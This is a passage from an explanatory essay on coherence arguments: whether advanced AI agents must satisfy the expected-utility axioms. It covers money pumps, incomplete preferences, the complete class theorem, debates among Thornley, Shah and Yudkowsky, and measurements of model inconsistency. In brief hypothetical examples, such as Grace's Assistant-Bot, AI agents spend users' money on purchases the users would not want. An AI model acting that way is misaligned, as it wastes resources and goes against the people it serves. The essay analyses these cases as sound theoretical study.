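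The policy resembles resolute choice but requires less of the agent. A resolute agent may have to keep contract A when it would rather have C, which is why Gustafsson calls resolute choice irrational. Thornley's agent, by contrast, keeps the album when it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

Both approaches violate separability because they let the agent's past affect its choice. Someone who has the album and never had the chance to keep the egg may pay a dollar to swap the album for the egg. Someone who gave up the egg for the album may not, although both now face the same two options. A defender of completeness could insist on separability here too, but it is harder to see why an agent should accept it when violating it does the agent no harm and protects it from a loss.

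*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) treats agents with gaps more formally, presenting theorems in reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. Its choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. Roughly, an agent rules out a plan if it strictly prefers another available plan, and later continues only with plans it hasn't ruled out. When you meet the trader, you have three plans: keep the egg, swap once and keep the album, or swap twice. You prefer keeping the egg to the result of swapping twice, so at the start you rule out swapping twice. You can then follow either of the other plans.

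Critics of such rules worry about trammelling. As an agent turns down more options, the policy restricts more of its later choices, and the agent may come to act as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the egg, for example, you treat the album as better than the egg minus a dollar. One critic objected that Petersen's rule doesn't prevent trammelling but only moves all of it to the start, when the agent settles on a plan. This is partly right, since the agent's preference gaps no longer affect its choices while it carries out the plan. But they still affect which plan it settles on. If the trader had added a dollar to the egg before you chose, you might still have chosen the album.

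### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley also went through the results that people had called coherence theorems and compared their contents with what people had said about them.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows | Does it involve dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | The four axioms, for lotteries with known probabilities | The agent is coherent | No |
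| Savage | A longer list of axioms, for acts with unknown probabilities | The agent maximizes expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences | No |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Axioms about preferences among propositions | A similar representation by probabilities and utilities | No |
| Dutch book results | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | Unless those degrees obey the rules of probability, it will accept bets that lose for certain | Yes, but they only constrain beliefs |
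| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief have the same structure as probabilities | No |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over results in each possible situation | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

The von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey results are representation theorems that assume completeness, so they can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to show such a loss, but Thornley points out that their conclusions aren't theorems. They depend on substantive premises about how agents choose, such as that an agent won't take account of what it has turned down.

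The Dutch book results do involve sure losses. Suppose you believe to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it won't, and you will pay up to 60p for a bet that pays £1 if you are right. A bookmaker can sell you both bets for £1.20, and you will collect only £1 whatever the weather. You can also lose for certain if you don't update your beliefs by conditionalization, which means that when you learn something, you adopt the probabilities you previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. But these results don't determine what you should want, since you could have perfectly consistent beliefs about the weather and still have a gap between the egg and the album.

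The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument. The umbrella case illustrates the theorem if we keep the original utilities and add a poncho.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Take the poncho | 2 | 7 |

Neither the umbrella nor taking nothing beats the poncho in both kinds of weather. But tossing a coin to decide between them does, with an average utility of 2.5 if it rains and 7.5 if it is dry. The poncho is therefore dominated, and it isn't the best choice at any probability of rain. It beats the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 40%, and it beats taking nothing only if the chance is above 60%. The umbrella is best if the chance is above 50%, and taking nothing is best if it is below 50%.

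A graph shows why this works in general. Each policy is a point, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in dry weather on the other, and all policies that randomize are included. The undominated policies lie on the outer edge of the resulting shape. The slope of a straight line that touches the edge at one of these points gives the probabilities for which the policy at that point is best.

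This proof needs a number for each policy in each kind of weather. Thornley explains that if an agent's preferences are incomplete, no single utility function represents them, so we can't plot its policies as points. Without those points, we can't draw the line that gives the probabilities. The example also assumes that the walker values a coin toss at the average of its possible results, which means it assumes the walker maximizes expected utility when the chances are known. The theorem extends this to cases where they are unknown.

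Completeness isn't the only obstacle. *Let's look for coherence theorems* restates the general claim as a precise conjecture that, in games where a player may act many times, a strategy is dominated unless it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. It then gives a counterexample in which someone has secretly chosen a whole number. You can refuse to play, or you can pick a number by counting up to it, one step per turn. You lose if you pick the secret number and win if you pick any other. You prefer winning to not playing, and not playing to losing.

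Refusing to play isn't dominated, because whatever number you might pick, there is one case in which you would lose. But refusing doesn't maximize expected utility. Suppose that winning is better than refusing by some amount w, and losing is worse than refusing by some amount l. Your probabilities for the secret number have to add up to 1, and there are infinitely many numbers, so you must think some of them extremely improbable. If you pick a number with probability p, your expected gain over refusing is

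(1 − p) × w − p × l,

which is positive if p is small enough. So for any probabilities and utilities, some number is a better choice than refusing.

The player's ranking of the three results is complete and transitive, so the counterexample doesn't depend on incomplete preferences. A player who refuses to bet resembles someone who violates continuity by refusing any risk of death for a second chocolate bar. A reader objected that the essay's definition of domination is too strict, since a player who turns down every bet that might lose is obviously missing out. The author replied that we can't appeal to good odds, because the theorem was supposed to show that the player must have probabilities. According to the essay, the complete class theorem shows that the conjecture holds for one-turn games. The essay leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

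### Cycles and transitivity

In a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem without the axioms, by assuming that an agent has no vulnerabilities. Thornley thinks this may be the original source of the claim that only expected utility maximizers are safe from exploitation, and he makes two objections to the paper.

One objection is that Omohundro overlooks completeness, and so treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Its preferences contain no cycle, because it doesn't prefer C to A, but they aren't transitive, because it doesn't prefer A to C either.

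One of Thornley's readers tried to construct a money pump for this agent. The agent first chooses between A and C, and may take C because of the gap. It then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it ends up paying two pence for A, which it could have had for free at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knows the offers in advance will take A at the start, because it will see that taking C leads to A minus two pence, and it prefers A to that.

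If the agent is indifferent between A and C, a different pump can exploit it. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A, then trades A for C plus a dollar, which leaves it with C again and a dollar poorer. Thornley accepted that this pump works against that kind of violation, but it doesn't work against an agent with a gap, which may refuse the last trade.

Thornley also objects that Omohundro overlooks continuity. Omohundro describes his argument about lotteries as a simpler variant of one that Green published in 1987, but Thornley notes that Green assumed all the axioms except independence. Even for independence, Green claimed to provide only qualified support.

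Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that a theorem about exploitation is easy to prove, and he gave one. Let m(X, Y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation X to situation Y, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose nobody can money-pump the agent, meaning that its payments on any round trip add up to zero or less. Then if m(X, Y) and m(Y, Z) are both positive, m(Z, X) must be negative. Otherwise the agent would pay to go from X to Y, pay again to go to Z, and return to X without getting any money back. The traveller in the taxis violates this condition.

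Shah acknowledged that his theorem has built-in assumptions. He assumes completeness by assigning a price to every move, since an agent with gaps may not have one exact price for moving from the egg to the album. He also assumes that the agent's prices don't change over time. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but said that it only rules out cycles. An agent could satisfy it without being coherent.

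Shah and Thornley then found that they agreed about most of the mathematics. Both accepted that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences but isn't coherent, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The number-guessing game suggests that even this claim needs some restriction on the kinds of games involved. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Shah thought it unreasonable to expect an informal description of a theorem to include every assumption. Thornley replied that adding the words "with complete preferences" would have been easy.

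### Is the definition too narrow?

Other critics said that Thornley had refuted a claim that no one else had made. Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-inflicted loss. Plenty of theorems fit this definition, including the Dutch book results and Shah's theorem.

People can use "coherence theorem" in this looser sense, but that doesn't help the coherence argument, which needs a result about all four axioms. Together, a theorem that rules out cycles and one that requires consistent beliefs still allow an agent to have gaps in its preferences.

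Yudkowsky also replied to Thornley. He proposed deriving transitivity from the usual cycle of trades. To derive completeness, he proposed swapping any two goods that the agent can't compare in whichever direction would complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference between them shouldn't object. Adding the complete class theorem would then produce the theorem that Thornley said didn't exist. Thornley answered that the cycle of trades rules out only cyclic preferences, and that an agent following his policy would object to some of the swaps.

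Yudkowsky compared Thornley's argument to saying that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. He wanted an example of something powerful that steers the future, with its preferences and actual choices spelled out, so that he could see that it was neither coherent nor dominated. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison, since we can represent it as indifferent among all options, which makes its preferences complete. He described an agent with a preferential gap between A and B and another between A− and B, but didn't describe a full pattern of choices.

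We can construct one from the egg and the album. In one situation, the agent can have the egg for free or the album for a dollar, and it buys the album. In another, it can have the album for free or the egg for a dollar, and it buys the egg. It would always rather have either of them for free than pay for it. No utility function u over these outcomes fits this behaviour, because it would have to satisfy

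u(album − $1) ≥ u(egg) > u(egg − $1) ≥ u(album) > u(album − $1).

If the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and a dollar's difference wouldn't give it a preference, neither purchase goes against its preferences. It also complies with Thornley's policy, because it hasn't previously turned anything down.

It is harder to say whether this behaviour is dominated. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of the two situations the agent faces. If it plans to buy in both, it has an even chance of getting the album or the egg, and pays a dollar either way. If it plans to take the free item in both, it has the same chances and keeps the dollar. The second plan looks clearly better. But for each result of the toss taken separately, the agent has no preference between the free item and the one it would buy.

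Philosophers have studied the same conflict in opaque sweetening cases. Suppose one closed box holds the egg and another holds the album, you don't know which is which, and someone adds a dollar to the box on the left. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) compares two principles that apply here. Under Stochastic Dominance, you must prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer, so you must prefer the box on the left. Under Statewise Maximality, you don't have to prefer it, because whichever box holds the egg, you have no preference between the two boxes' contents. The paper argues for Stochastic Dominance.

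If they are right, the agent that buys in both situations has a bad plan, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that it isn't the example he asked for. But an agent can avoid this mistake and still have incomplete preferences. Suppose it has the two utility functions from the earlier example, one favouring the egg and the other the album. Taking the free items has a higher expected utility than buying under both functions, so the agent prefers that plan. It may have no preference between that plan and taking the egg in both situations. Each of these two plans would also suit some coherent agent, so someone who saw only the agent's behaviour in this problem might not be able to tell that its preferences were incomplete.

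This suggests that agents with gaps in their preferences need not suffer a certain loss, but that the better they plan across many situations, the harder it may be to distinguish them from coherent agents by watching them carry out one plan. Neither side quite stated this compromise.

### Support from a whole theory

Some defenders of expected utility theory don't want to rest their case on any single theorem. They say that people who work on AI safety are already interested in goal-directed systems, because we want AI systems to achieve goals for us and worry about systems with bad goals, and so need some mathematics for studying goal-directed behaviour. In their view, the theorems give expected utility theory moderate support because their assumptions fit our intuitions about such behaviour, but much more support comes from the success of the fields built on it, including control theory,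 learning theory and game theory. They think a critic should do more than question an axiom, and should show where the existing theory fails and how an alternative does better.

This is a good reason to use expected utility theory as a research tool. It is a weaker reason to predict that every advanced AI agent will be coherent, since a theory can be useful for studying a system that only approximately fits it.

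An idealized financial market doesn't, in general, behave like a single expected utility maximizer, even though it never wastes resources, in the sense that no rearrangement of its trades would make one trader better off without making another worse off. Prices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and trading changes that distribution, so the market's response to the same offer can change over time. A single agent with several competing sets of priorities might behave the same way.

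### What counts as a preference

The verdict on the completeness pump also depends on what we mean by a preference and what we want the axiom for.

Someone who uses the axioms as a definition can make completeness true by stipulating that an agent is indifferent between two options whenever it has no settled tendency to choose one over the other. You are then indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar. But you still prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so your preferences now violate transitivity, and the stipulation has not made you any more coherent.

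For someone measuring utilities, a gap in an agent's preferences is a reason to report a range or, following Nau, a set of utility functions, and doesn't necessarily mean the agent has done anything wrong. If the axioms are advice, the money pump gives an agent with gaps a reason to change something, but the agent could keep its gaps and keep track of what it has turned down. Only someone who also accepts separability has to conclude that the gaps themselves are the problem.

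Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and notes that the money pump may succeed on this definition. An agent disposed to swap the egg for the album on some occasions, and the album for the egg minus a dollar on others, may sometimes do both in a row and lose a dollar. We can't assume that some further judgement will stop it, because its preferences consist only of its dispositions.

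But a disposition can depend on what happened earlier. An agent might be disposed to accept the egg minus a dollar if it never had the egg, but to refuse it if it had given the egg up. The pump would fail against that agent even on Bales's definition. So Exploitability, the premise that any violation of the axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, is false as it stands. We could repair it by restricting it to agents that ignore options they have turned down. But then an advanced AI with incomplete preferences could avoid exploitation by remembering those options.

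## Predicting that advanced AI agents will satisfy the axioms

Even if the axioms are good advice, people often ignore good advice, so we still need a reason to think that AI agents will follow it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will comply with expected utility theory, while recognizing that humans often don't.

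Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that coherence arguments don't themselves make irrational agents rational. If AI agents come to satisfy the axioms, something in the world will have to make them do so. Grace suggests three candidates: the agent itself, the design and training processes that produce it, and competition with other agents. The coherence argument works only if at least one of these is strong enough to support Avoidance, Bales's premise that advanced AI agents won't be open to sure losses.

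### Agents that repair themselves

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claims that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics. His later lecture, *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a system that plays chess. Programmers might be able to describe that goal directly, but if they also want the system to play checkers, it has to decide before each action which game to pursue and how to weigh one against the other. A utility function would settle this by giving every outcome a number.

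The system needs some way to choose between the games, but it doesn't have to be a utility function. The system could always put chess first and use checkers only to break ties, which violates continuity. Or it could have a preferential gap between a good game of chess and a good game of checkers, and choose between them by tossing a coin. It would have a reason to replace these methods only if they made it worse off.

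Even then, it might not be able to. AI Impacts lists roughly what has to be true for an agent to reform itself without outside help:

- It can detect the problem, which may be hard if the problem lies in how all its preferences fit together.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of a loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is in a position to change its own preferences.

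An AI system might understand exactly what is wrong with its preferences but have no access to the parts of itself that produce them. Bales isn't sure that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves to correct their preferences, so he considers a version of the argument that relies mostly on the work people will do on them.

### Optimization from outside

Developers will keep and improve the AI systems that do well and abandon the others. They will probably use AI to help, for example by having it generate training data. If exploitability makes a system less competent, these practices should reduce exploitability.

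As Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital article, those involved only have to notice particular losses, such as the wasted taxi fares, and don't have to care about the axioms.

Yudkowsky accepts that no agent with limited computing power can be perfectly consistent. Suppose you ask an agent how likely a mathematical theorem is to be true, and it says 40%. You then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma is very useful for proving the theorem, and after considering it, the agent says 60%. These answers are inconsistent, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The agent never held both opinions at the same time, but it could only avoid giving such answers by thinking of every useful lemma beforehand.

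He therefore prefers the more cautious claim that humans won't be able to predict specific violations. He argues that if a predictable mistake is big enough for us to care about, removing it will be worth the effort for the agent.

This doesn't imply that the agent satisfies the axioms. After a careful proofreader has gone through a long book, you can't say where the remaining misprints are, but you can be fairly sure there are some. Yudkowsky assumes that if we can't predict any specific violation, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. This is sensible when we are predicting one choice, since any particular mistake we predicted would probably not happen. It is riskier when a single violation would make a plan fail, and Yudkowsky warns developers not to make the safety of their methods depend on the agent being coherent.

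He also mentions several loopholes. The process that produces an agent might miss some kind of violation, although the agent would have to tolerate it too. Someone might build a powerful system by running known algorithms on a huge amount of computing power, and then prevent it from improving itself. There might be something better than expected utility theory that nobody has discovered yet. And some violations might do the agent no harm, in which case removing them wouldn't be worth even a little computing power.

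The agent that has preferential gaps and remembers what it has turned down may fit this last loophole, and so may the agent that violates continuity by always minimizing the chance of the worst outcome first. If optimization only removes sure losses, it will leave both agents unchanged. Humans could also predict these violations in advance, which makes them exceptions even to Yudkowsky's more cautious claim.

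Another problem is that training mostly corrects mistakes that come up during training. Bales, citing the AI safety writer Wei Dai, says we might expect a system to resemble an expected utility maximizer in situations similar to those it was trained on. Suppose developers train a travel-booking agent on single trips. Its preferences among three cities could form a cycle without ever lowering its score, because it never books three trips in a row. If a customer asks it to plan a year of continuous travel, it may keep booking trips around the same three cities.

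### A board that votes in circles

Bales also compares AI agents with organizations that already face strong competition. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are the directors of a company and have to choose among three projects. These rankings produce the pattern in his example:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

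Each director's preferences are transitive. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Z over X. So the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Suppose the board has chosen X, and each director would spend £10,000 of the company's money to move to a project they prefer. A consultant offers to arrange a switch to Z for £10,000, and Alice and Carol vote for it. He then offers a switch to Y for the same fee, and Bob and Carol vote for that. Finally, Alice and Bob vote to pay him another £10,000 to switch back to X. The company has spent £30,000 and has the project it started with, and every director would regard the money as wasted.

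Yet many company boards decide by majority vote, even though they operate in highly competitive markets. Bales infers that either this kind of exploitation isn't a serious danger in practice or majority voting has benefits that outweigh it. Both seem plausible. A consultant would rarely know how every director ranks every project, and a board could stop the consultant by refusing to reopen settled questions, without any director's preferences changing.

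Bales makes a similar point about democracies. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X, but some countries remain democracies despite intense international competition.

He describes these comparisons as suggestive, not decisive. Developers can retrain an AI system, but a company can't retrain its directors to agree. And companies that survive with cyclic preferences might still do better without them. But the examples do show that a known violation of transitivity can persist for a long time under strong competition.

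### The benefits of immunity

An agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will ever offer it. Bales points out that someone can exploit an agent only if they know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and are able to. If an agent has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit those preferences.

An agent can also lose money without anyone trying to exploit it, as the traveller does by taking taxis. Bales thinks this gives the agent a reason to remove only the violations likely to cause trouble ordinarily. The case for removing all violations depends on adversaries, who could search for any weakness.

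Adversaries may find it easier to exploit AI systems than people. Bales notes that someone might get hold of an AI system's source code. Developers can also run many copies of one system, so a trader who discovered a cycle in its preferences could exploit every copy.

But an adversary can exploit an agent in other ways. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and countries threaten each other with force. These methods work just as well on coherent agents. An agent that believes a forged painting is genuine may pay a fortune for it even if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Making the agent coherent might only lead the adversary to use one of these methods instead of a money pump.

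### The costs of immunity

Developers who spend time removing violations can't spend that time on something else. Bales suggests that they might do better to improve an AI's understanding of financial markets, which would protect it from investors who know more than it does. He acknowledges that developers might not have to choose if they had the resources to make every improvement they wanted, but he doubts that they will have enough.

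Maximizing expected utility also takes computation. If an agent describes the world using 20 yes-or-no facts, it has about a million possible states to consider, and with 40 facts it has about a trillion. Some researchers argue that this makes it unrealistic even to act *as if* one maximized expected utility, since an agent that always made the right choice would somehow have to solve the same problem. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, because the agent could use a simpler description of the world or an approximate method. But a simpler description may leave out something important, and getting closer to the right answers still takes computation.

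Greater intelligence could make the axioms harder to satisfy. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying them, while humans violate them in various ways. One possible explanation is that more intelligent creatures notice more differences between outcomes, and so have more preferences to keep consistent. The number of sets of three outcomes that could form a cycle rises from one when there are three outcomes to 161,700 when there are 100.

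The last problem arises when an AI with cyclic preferences helps to train its successor. If the traveller in the taxi example were an AI, it could give its successor transitive preferences by reversing one preference in the cycle, so that the successor prefers San Jose to Berkeley. A successor in Berkeley would then pay $50 to go to San Jose and stay there. The original AI prefers Berkeley, so by its standards the successor would have paid $50 to make things worse. Reversing either of the other preferences would cause the same kind of problem.

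This argument assumes that the AI cares about what happens regardless of which system causes it. Even if it does, an AI that expects to keep travelling might still prefer to hand over to a successor that takes one bad taxi ride and stops, because it would otherwise spend $150 on every trip around the loop.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits, and he rejects Avoidance. He doesn't quantify either, and both will depend on what the AI is for. An agent that constantly trades with strangers has much more to gain from immunity than one that summarizes documents. But the coherence argument depends on Avoidance being true of advanced AI agents in general, and nobody has shown that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for all of them.

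### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

The traveller thinks each taxi ride is worth $50, but also thinks spending $150 to end up where it started is a waste of money. Most people would say the second judgement is right and the traveller should stop taking taxis. But the traveller could also reason that since each ride was worth the fare, spending $150 on all three was a good idea. AI Impacts mentions this possibility in explaining why an agent might not be motivated to reform.

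These preferences conflict, and the traveller can't tell from the conflict alone which to give up. Grace is unsure whether a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, although she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

Yudkowsky's version of the example makes the answer easier by assuming that the traveller has coherent preferences about money, or about the things money can buy. If the traveller is saving for a house and knows exactly what the house is worth to it, the taxi rides conflict with its other plans, and it has a reason to stop. An agent whose preferences about money were as confused as its preferences about cities would have less reason to stop. So self-repair is most likely when an agent is already mostly coherent.

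Grace herself argues only that incoherence creates a pressure towards coherence, which may or may not be strong enough to change the agent. She illustrates this with Assistant-Bot, which manages someone's gym membership. It offers to buy a membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend.

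Some utility function fits this series of purchases. But suppose that Assistant-Bot really wants both to save the user's money and to get better memberships, and that it weighs these goals differently each time it compares two options. Then it is giving away money for nothing, and its own preference for money gives it a reason to change. If it does change, Grace expects its new preferences to be similar but less conflicted. It will probably settle on a consistent price for gym access rather than develop a strong new preference for evening discounts.

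She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure evidently wasn't strong enough to make us coherent. But she warns against inferring too much from this, because some minds may be easier to reform than others, and computers have quickly learned things that took humans a very long time.

### What developers and customers want

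When developers or customers apply the pressure, it doesn't matter whether the agent's own preferences give it a reason to change. Developers and customers judge losses by their own preferences, so they will favour agents that do what they want, which may not be the same as favouring coherent agents.

In one of Grace's examples, you wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI might be coherent and value red balls more on Tuesdays, but you would still want to change it.

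Customers might also prefer an agent that violates the axioms. Many people make the Allais choices, and not all of them want to correct themselves as Savage did. If they use an AI agent to choose their investments, they may be happiest with one that makes the Allais choices for them. A rival agent that insisted on satisfying independence might lose their business. (If the agent only cares about pleasing its customers, its own preferences could still be coherent, but no utility function over sums of money would fit its choices.)

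Competition would favour coherence more directly in markets where agents trade for themselves and keep the profits. Even there, it would do so only if violating the axioms lost them enough money to matter compared with their other weaknesses.

### Does capability bring consistency?

The arguments for Avoidance assume that AI systems will become more coherent as they become more capable. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

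Sohl-Dickstein used "coherent" more loosely than decision theorists do. To test the theory, he recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organizations. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He told the second group to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess".

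The raters tended to judge more intelligent entities less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organizations or AI models. They also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and suggests that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its reasons for acting. He also notes that an agent can become less coherent and still get better at achieving its goals, if its abilities grow fast enough to make up for the wasted effort.

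Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was a member of the team. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average:

error = bias² + variance.

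They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the correct answer is 10, and a model answers 6 half the time and 10 the other half. Its average answer is 8, which is 2 away from the correct answer, so bias² is 4. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is also 4. The total error is 8, and the error-incoherence is 4/8, or 0.5. If the model always answered 6, its variance would be 0, and so would its error-incoherence.

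The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025.

| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 | Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning |
| General-knowledge questions (MMLU) | Qwen3, with up to 32 billion parameters | In larger models, it was lower on easy questions and about the same or higher on the hardest |
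| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench) | Models including o3-mini and o4-mini | It was higher on problems that took more actions |
| Imitating a simple optimization algorithm | Small models trained for the experiment | It was higher in larger models, because bias fell faster than variance |

Questions that take more reasoning are often harder, which might explain the first result. To check this, the researchers compared a model's shorter and longer answers to the same question. The longer answers had substantially higher error-incoherence, though both groups were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear, and the researchers describe the upward trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

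They also found ways to reduce error-incoherence. Letting models reason for longer reduced it slightly in every model they tested this way except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the science questions worked better. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

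Another objection in the critique is that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, even though it hardly makes any errors. A member of the research team agreed with some of the criticism and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The paper originally used the term "incoherence", which a later version changed to "error-incoherence".

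Neither name refers to the axioms. Suppose a developer runs three copies of a model that rank projects X, Y and Z in the same way as Alice, Bob and Carol, and has them vote on each pair. The combined system will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X on every run, so it is consistent across runs but violates transitivity. Conversely, an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes satisfies all four axioms, but it might give a different answer every time.

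So these experiments don't show whether more capable models are closer to satisfying the axioms or further from it. To find out, researchers have to ask models to choose between options and check whether the choices are consistent with each other. The experiments do count against the idea that greater capability automatically brings every kind of consistency.

### What we can still predict

After rejecting Avoidance, Bales proposes a weaker version, that optimization will push advanced AI to more closely approximate agents that can't be exploited. The push will be stronger in situations that an AI is likely to encounter, and stronger still where exploitation is a serious risk.

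An agent can approximate an expected utility maximizer in more than one way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a standard model of noisy choice called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility).

If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β increases, it becomes more likely to choose the option with the highest expected utility. In the original umbrella case, taking the umbrella was worth 5 and leaving it was worth 4. An agent with a β of 1 would take the umbrella 73% of the time, and one with a β of 5 would take it more than 99% of the time.

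But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this model can't account for people's systematic departures from expected utility theory. Random error alone doesn't explain why someone reliably makes the Allais choices. An AI agent could likewise become less erratic as it improved and still violate independence in the same way every time. So a prediction that AI agents will become approximately coherent also needs to specify which violations we expect to disappear.

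Advanced AI agents are most likely to avoid axiom violations that are easy to fix and that repeatedly make them lose something that they, their developers or their users care about. For example, an agent that manages money for a long time probably won't keep paying for trades that return it to where it started, because someone will notice the losses. The same applies to violations of independence that lead it to pay for a swap and then pay again to reverse it.

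The strongest prediction that coherence arguments support is that advanced AI agents with preferences will tend to stop violating the axioms in ways that cause frequent, noticeable and easily prevented losses in the situations they actually face. There is much less reason to expect their preferences to become complete or continuous, since an agent can avoid sure losses without either property. The arguments don't apply to AI systems that don't have preferences.

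## Working out what a utility function implies about behaviour

Bales's last premise, Informativeness, is that knowing an AI agent satisfies all four axioms would help us predict what it will do. Bales argues that this knowledge would not help at all, because any behaviour maximizes the expectation of some utility function.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Call everything that happens, including every action the agent takes, a history, and let h* be the history that actually occurs. The proof takes two lines:

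1. Let u(h*) = 1, and let u(h) = 0 for every other history h.

2. At each step, the agent's action left some chance of h*, and any other action would have ruled h* out, so the agent always took the action with the highest expected utility.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses a version of this construction, which others had given before him. His utility function gives one point for each step where the agent does what its policy prescribes, given the history so far. The function also covers what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

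Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximize expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit either of them. Shah thinks it makes little sense to talk about exploiting the robot, since it hardly seems to have preferences. The robot could even be intelligent in some sense, if it contained an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that depends on what people choose to build and doesn't follow from the axioms.

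The construction also works for behaviour that looks like a textbook violation, such as a cycle of preferences. Bales describes a trader who starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Suppose the trader gets one unit of utility from having a banana after the first trade, one from having a carrot after the second and one from having an apple after the third, and loses 0.1 for each penny. Making all three trades is then the trader's best option, worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. Stopping after two is worth 1.8, stopping after one 0.9, and keeping the apple throughout 1.

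Preferences over histories can still be incoherent. Someone who prefers one history to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first violates transitivity. But only one history ever happens, so we can't watch them make all three choices. The axioms constrain preferences among options that an agent mostly never faces, and whatever it actually does is compatible with some preferences that satisfy them.

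### How finely to describe outcomes

The trader's cycle disappeared because we replaced "an apple" with "an apple after the third trade". Such a change is sometimes reasonable. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid for flights and ended up back home. The passenger isn't worried, because they wanted the trip. The traveller in the taxis might likewise enjoy riding around the Bay Area. But if we always allow such redescriptions, no behaviour will count as violating transitivity.

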